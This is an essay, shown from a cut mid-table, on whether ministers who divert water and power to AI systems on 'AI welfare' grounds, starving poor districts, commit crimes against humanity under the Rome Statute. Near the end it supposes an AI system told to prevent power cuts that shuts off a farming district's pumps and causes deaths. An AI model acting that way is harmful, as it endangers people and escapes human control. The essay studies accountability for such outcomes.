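| Extermination | No: nobody knows that deaths will follow | Doubtful: the attack is hard to prove, and "calculated" may require purpose | Yes, if enough people die | Possible, if there are mass deaths; "calculated" is disputed here too |
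| Other inhumane acts | No: nobody intends or foresees the suffering | Possible: knowledge is enough, but the attack is hard to prove | Yes | Likely, if the siege is part of an attack on civilians |
| Genocide | No | No: the ministers do not want to destroy a group | No, unless they single out a protected group | No, unless the aim is to destroy a protected group |
| Proposed crime of starvation | No: there is no policy of attack | Possible under ABILA's text and the joint text, unlikely under Uruguay's | Yes | Yes, if the siege is part of an attack on civilians |

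### Market drift, mass killing and siege

In variant A, nobody knows that people will starve, and carelessness about hunger is not a crime under the statute. The buyers' status as private companies matters less, because an organization's policy can underlie a crime against humanity, and the ICC Office of the Prosecutor accepts that a corporation can sometimes be such an organization. If a company's directors learned that their purchases were starving a district and kept buying, a prosecutor could argue that their conduct was a private version of variant B. But the deaths would still result from prices that every buyer had helped to raise, which was also the problem with calling biofuels a crime against humanity.

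Because the ministers in variant C want people to die, they satisfy even the strictest reading of extermination, and their policy is an attack. If foreign aid kept everyone alive, prosecutors could still charge an attempt. Article 25(3)(f) defines an attempt as a "substantial step" towards a crime that fails for reasons independent of the accused's intentions (reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*). A minister who reopened the canals before anyone died would not be guilty of an attempt if he had given up the plan completely and voluntarily.

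Variant C is probably not genocide, however many people die. The ministers want fewer humans because humans use energy. A prosecutor could argue that the country's population is a national group, but the ministers did not choose their victims for their nationality and would want fewer foreigners too. In Cambodia, the genocide convictions concerned the Vietnamese and Cham minorities, although many more Khmers died.

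The answer could change if the ministers took water mainly from one ethnic group's valleys. Millar (2025), in *Has the ICC just advanced accountability for wartime environmental damage?*, examines a new prosecution policy under which the cumulative loss of water and cropland may be evidence of genocidal conditions of life, in peace as well as in war. The policy would make slow deprivation easier to prosecute, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent to destroy the group.

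In Variant D, the government commits a familiar crime with AI welfare as a new excuse. AI welfare might explain why the government took the district's water and electricity, but not why the army stopped the food, which data centres cannot use. The government also expected the shortages to bring about a surrender, so the evidence would probably satisfy even judges who require a purpose to starve civilians. In a civil war, the ICC could hear the charge only if the 2019 amendment applies.

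A war elsewhere in the country would not make variant B the war crime, because the transfers would still not be a method of warfare.

### Is the policy in variant B an attack?

A prosecutor would point out that the statute's definition of an attack on civilians does not require hostility towards the victims. From year 5, the ministers know that more transfers will kill people. Knowingly causing death is murder, one of the acts that can make up an attack, and the ministers do it across the whole country by cabinet decision.

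The prosecutor could also use a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that Luciano quotes. The judges decided whether an attack was systematic by looking for features such as a political objective or ideology, significant public resources and the involvement of high-level authorities. Variant B has all of these, and its ideology is the pursuit of total welfare.

The defence would answer that these features show organization, not an attack. ICC trial judges have read "directed against" as requiring that civilians be the primary target of an attack rather than its incidental victims. The ministers want water and land, and their policy would work just as well if the poorest families found food elsewhere.

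The defence could add that the prosecutor's argument would classify many ordinary policies as attacks. A transport minister who raises the speed limit on every motorway can be practically certain that more people will die. That policy is also national, deliberate and repeated every year.

This is a serious problem for the prosecution, although the two policies differ in important ways. Drivers share the benefits of higher speeds as well as the risks, while in variant B the poorest people lose food and AI systems gain. The ministers could also prevent the deaths by redistributing a small amount of food. In year 5, the country still has enough for everyone, and bringing the poorest fifth up to 2,100 kcal a day would take about 1.4% of the national food supply, or 39 kcal a day from each of the other eight million people. A government that refuses to do this is doing more than allocating water.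 But the definition of an attack does not mention who benefits or how easily the deaths could be prevented, so these differences are a stronger basis for moral condemnation than for a conviction.

Article 22(2), the rule of strict construction, also makes the prosecutor's case harder. It rules out analogy, so he cannot argue that taking a village's water is as bad as shelling it. He can argue that repeated, knowing killing fits the words of the definition, but if the judges find "directed against" ambiguous, they must interpret it in the ministers' favor. Article 22(3) allows that conduct may be criminal under international law outside the statute, so a national court applying a broader definition could reach a different result.

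If the only evidence is the transfers, the defence probably has the better argument, but evidence of force could change that. The government has to remove farmers to cover their farms with solar panels, and forcibly transferring people is itself a crime against humanity unless it is done on grounds that international law permits. The government may be within the law if it pays fair compensation after a proper hearing, but it is much easier to accuse of an attack if it sends troops to burn the farmhouses. Armed guards on the canals, a ban on leaving hungry districts or a refusal of foreign food would also help the prosecutor. Once he had proved an attack, he could treat the deaths from hunger as part of it.

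### When warnings become knowledge

Article 30 requires virtual certainty that deaths will follow, and repeated warnings do not necessarily amount to it. If advisers report every year that there is a 30% chance of famine deaths, a minister who has read five reports still knows only of a 30% chance, so he has been reckless repeatedly without being virtually certain.

The first deaths matter more than another warning. In year 2, when the poorest fifth fall below 2,100 kcal, ministers could honestly believe that families would cope. By year 5 people are dying, and the ministers intend to reduce the food supply further. Luciano similarly reasons that the Soviet leaders could foresee the consequences of their policy because "they had already occurred".

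The size of the population matters too. Suppose another year of transfers raises each poor person's risk of death by only 1 in 10,000. Any one of them will almost certainly survive, but among two million people that risk means about 200 extra deaths, and the chance of no extra deaths is close to zero. A minister who accepts the figure knows that people will die, although he cannot know which ones.

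He could still dispute the figure. If he honestly thinks the forecast is as likely to be wrong as right, he is aware of an even chance of 200 deaths, which is recklessness. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it means he lacked the required state of mind. The article's text does not require the mistake to be reasonable, though judges are less likely to believe in an unreasonable one. A minister who says he expected new greenhouses to replace the lost food might be believed in year 3, but probably not after several failed harvests. The ministers in variant B have no such defence, because they accept the health ministry's forecast. Believing that their policy was legal would not help them either, because a mistake about whether conduct is a crime is no excuse.

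In year 4, a minister might know that hunger will make thousands of people seriously ill but doubt that it will kill them. A charge of other inhumane acts, or of ABILA's proposed crime, could therefore cover earlier decisions than a charge of murder or extermination.

A new crime would not cover decisions already taken, because the Rome Statute bars convictions for conduct that was not a crime when it took place. This rule favours gradual policies, because much of the land and water may already have been diverted by the time people recognize the harm and change the law.

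### Is knowledge enough for "calculated"?

Extermination also requires that the conditions of life be "calculated" to destroy part of the population. As with the trade minister in the dam example, the guilt of the ministers in variant B depends on whether knowledge is enough, which is unsettled.

The Gaza warrants give some support to the view that it is. The judges accepted that the shortages in Gaza met the "calculated" test, but did not publicly find that either accused man wanted to destroy part of the population. The support is limited because they left extermination out of the warrants.

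The defence would again rely on Article 22(2) to argue for the narrower meaning of "calculated". A prosecutor could reply that the rule applies only if doubt remains after judges have read the word in context, alongside Article 30 and the Elements of Crimes. This reply is persuasive, but a cautious prosecutor would not depend on it.

Murder is a safer charge, because knowledge is enough for it, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the attack.

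### Can anyone trace the deaths to one decision?

Between years 5 and 6, the poorest fifth lose another 38 kcal a day. If officials make that year's transfers through fifty equal permits, each permit takes less than one kcal a day from each person. No doctor could connect a death to a particular permit, and an official who signed one could argue that cancelling it would have made no noticeable difference.

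A prosecutor would do better to charge the ministers over the policy, since their decision to continue the transfers caused the whole year's loss. Suppose epidemiologists find that 9,000 people died of hunger in year 6, and estimate that 6,000 would have died even if the transfers had stopped. On those figures, the decision caused about 3,000 deaths. No one could say which of the 9,000 people those were, but the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges held that a prosecutor does not have to name the victims of extermination.

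The defence would attack the estimate of 6,000 because it describes something that did not happen. In Cambodia, appeal judges rejected death estimates based on weak samples. The prosecutor would have a stronger case in variant B if the government had kept good death records and its own health ministry had made the forecast.

The other 6,000 deaths resulted from transfers that the ministers made before they knew people would die. To hold the ministers responsible for those deaths, a prosecutor would have to argue that failing to return the land and water was a crime. That would be difficult, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions.

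Each minister could also say that the cabinet would have continued without his vote, but this is a weak defence if the ministers acted together. ICC judges convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of using child soldiers because he had shared in a plan to build an army and control a region. Recruiting children was a consequence of the plan, not its aim. By the same reasoning, ministers who agree on a plan to expand AI can be responsible for crimes they are virtually certain it will lead to.

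### Good motives

The ministers in variant B would say they wanted to do the most good. That is their motive, but Article 30 concerns their intent. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others intends to kill him, even if the surgeon deeply regrets it.

The definition of starvation that Mexico and the State of Palestine proposed would make this explicit. Palestine's version of the draft treaty would also rule out "exceptional circumstances", such as a public emergency, as a justification for crimes against humanity, so a government could not justify them by declaring an electricity emergency.

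Motive still matters for persecution and genocide, where prosecutors have to prove why the accused chose the victims. It can also be evidence of a policy's purpose. If the ministers sincerely wanted to run more AI systems, that could explain the transfers without any intent to attack anyone. The welfare argument therefore helps them more in disputing that there was an attack than in justifying the deaths.

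Prosecutors could check whether the ministers' explanation is true. If most of the electricity went to systems that predict which advertisements people will click on, and no one in government believed these systems had any welfare, then the ministers lied about their motive, and judges would have reason to doubt the rest of their evidence. But the lie would not prove an attack on civilians, since selling advertising is not a motive for attacking them either.

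### The necessity defence

Article 31(1)(d) covers people who commit a crime to avoid death or serious injury. It combines duress, in which another person makes the threat, with necessity, in which the danger comes from circumstances. A warehouse guard who locks out hungry villagers because a gunman is threatening to shoot his son might have this defence. A soldier named Dražen Erdemović said that he would have been shot if he had not taken part in a massacre near Srebrenica. In 1997 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held, by three to two, that duress could not fully excuse killing innocent people. The Rome Statute does not exclude killing from the defence, but it sets strict conditions:

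- **The threat:** There must be a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, and it must cause the conduct. The ministers want to create more welfare, and losing the chance to do that is neither death nor injury.
- **The source:** If the threat comes from circumstances, they must be beyond the accused's control. A government that let AI systems multiply faster than the power supply helped to create the shortage.
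- **The response:** The accused must act "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat. The ministers could slow the growth of AI or give the poorest fifth 1.4% of the nation's food.
- **The harm:** The accused must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

The ministers' best argument concerns the last condition. If a digital mind can lose as much welfare as a person, they may sincerely believe that slowing the transfers would do more harm than 3,000 deaths. The article refers to the harm that the accused "intends", so the defence could argue that judges should use the ministers' own estimate. But a court that let defendants decide how much each life was worth would have to excuse any sincere fanatic. Even if the judges accepted that estimate, the defence would fail on the other conditions.

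Article 31(3) lets judges consider other defences, including those in national law. Some countries recognize a broader defence for people who choose the lesser of two evils, but courts have been reluctant to apply it to killing innocent people. In 1884 English judges refused to excuse Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to avoid starving. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board. In both cases the killing was meant to save lives. The ministers' argument is weaker because they are letting people die mainly to give others better or additional lives.

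### Could an AI system be a "person"?

The necessity defence applies to threats against the accused "or another person", and the statute does not define "person". The ministers might argue that a conscious AI system is a person and that cutting off its electricity would kill it.

The defence could point out that Article 25(1) limits the court's jurisdiction to "natural persons", while Article 31 says only "person", which might include beings that are not human. But the law already recognizes companies as persons, and no one can inflict bodily harm on a company. Even under the broader reading, an AI system would still need a life or a body that someone could threaten.

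The rest of the statute suggests that "person" means a human being. Article 21(3) requires judges to interpret the law consistently with internationally recognized human rights, which belong to humans. Article 22(2) does little to help the ministers, because it covers ambiguity in the definition of a crime, and "person" here appears in a defence. When ICC prosecutors mentioned AI "personhood" in their draft policy, they were discussing criminal responsibility, not whom the law protects.

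An AI system is therefore very unlikely to count as a person under the current text. Strong evidence that some systems were conscious would be a good reason for states to reconsider the statute, but it would not by itself change what their negotiators agreed in 1998. Even if a system did count as a person, shutting it down might not count as death if engineers could restart it from a saved copy.

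Sometimes protecting an AI system also protects people. If an official cuts power to irrigation pumps for an hour to keep a hospital's AI-controlled ventilators running, he is protecting the patients. He could have a good necessity defence without anyone having to decide whether the AI system is conscious.

### Who could stand trial

The ICC can try only natural persons, so it cannot try an AI system or a company. It can try a minister or a head of government, because Article 27 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* removes any exemption based on official position. Under Article 12, the court generally has jurisdiction only if the crime happened in a member state or the accused is a national of one. In their draft policy, prosecutors took the view that a crime can happen in more than one country when someone uses a computer in one country to cause harm in another. An executive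 abroad who cut off water to a town in a member state might therefore come within the court's jurisdiction, even if his own country was not a member.

In variant B, the ministers who chose to continue would be the main suspects. Junior officials could not use orders from above as a defence, because Article 33 treats an order to commit a crime against humanity as manifestly unlawful. But an official who signed one permit and never saw the health ministry's report would lack the necessary knowledge.

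Company executives are harder to convict. A person who assists a crime is liable under Article 25(3)(c) only if he does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an executive who buys diverted water to cool his machines is not trying to cause deaths. Article 25(3)(d) suits this case better because it covers someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. If the executive had read the year 5 report and then offered to build the pipeline, prosecutors could use this rule, but they would first have to prove that the ministers were committing a crime.

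Prosecutors can also make it harder for executives to claim ignorance. In the final cyber policy, quoted in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute serious international crimes* (2025), they say they may contact a corporation or its officers to confirm that the recipients know of their alleged involvement, "putting them on notice". The policy covers crimes committed or facilitated by digital means, which could include allocating water by software. Such a letter would be useful evidence of knowledge only if it explained how the company's actions were causing deaths.

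National courts could go further. The draft treaty on crimes against humanity would require states, where appropriate and subject to their own law, to make companies criminally, civilly or administratively liable too.

### When an AI system makes the allocation

A government might let an AI system decide each day who gets water and electricity. If ministers tell the system to maximize total welfare and know that it will starve people, they are using it as a tool and are no less responsible than if they had closed the canals themselves. This is true even if the software worked as its designers intended. In the draft policy, prosecutors said, for example, that using software that automatically selects and authorizes targets for attack could be a crime even if the owner permitted the use.

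The case is different if the system finds a plan no one expected. Suppose ministers tell it to prevent power cuts, and it does so by shutting off the pumps that supply a farming district. At first, no human has the state of mind required for a crime. If officials learn that people are dying and renew the system's authority anyway, they act with knowledge. If they just leave it running, a prosecutor has to argue that keeping it in operation is an act rather than an omission.

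Article 28 would not fill this gap if software alone chose to shut off the pumps. It makes superiors responsible for failing to stop subordinates' crimes that they knew about or consciously ignored, and a military commander can be liable even if he only should have known. But it requires that forces or subordinates commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction. Only a natural person can be guilty of such a crime, so there would be no subordinate's crime for which the minister could answer.

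Automation could therefore protect superiors. When clerks cut off the water knowing that people will die, their minister can be liable for ignoring the signs. If an AI system replaces the clerks, a prosecutor has to prove the minister's own intent and knowledge. The *Position Paper* from the AI working group of the ICC Bar Association (ICCBA) raises this kind of problem, asking how Articles 25 and 28 apply when AI comes between a human decision and its result. According to the American Society of International Law, prosecutors acknowledged in their final policy that they need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility.

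A legislature could reduce the problem without changing the Rome Statute. It could prohibit any automated cut to a district's food, water or power unless a named official has read a forecast of the effects on people there and signed an approval. That official could no longer attribute the decision to the machine, and the signature would help prove what the official knew.
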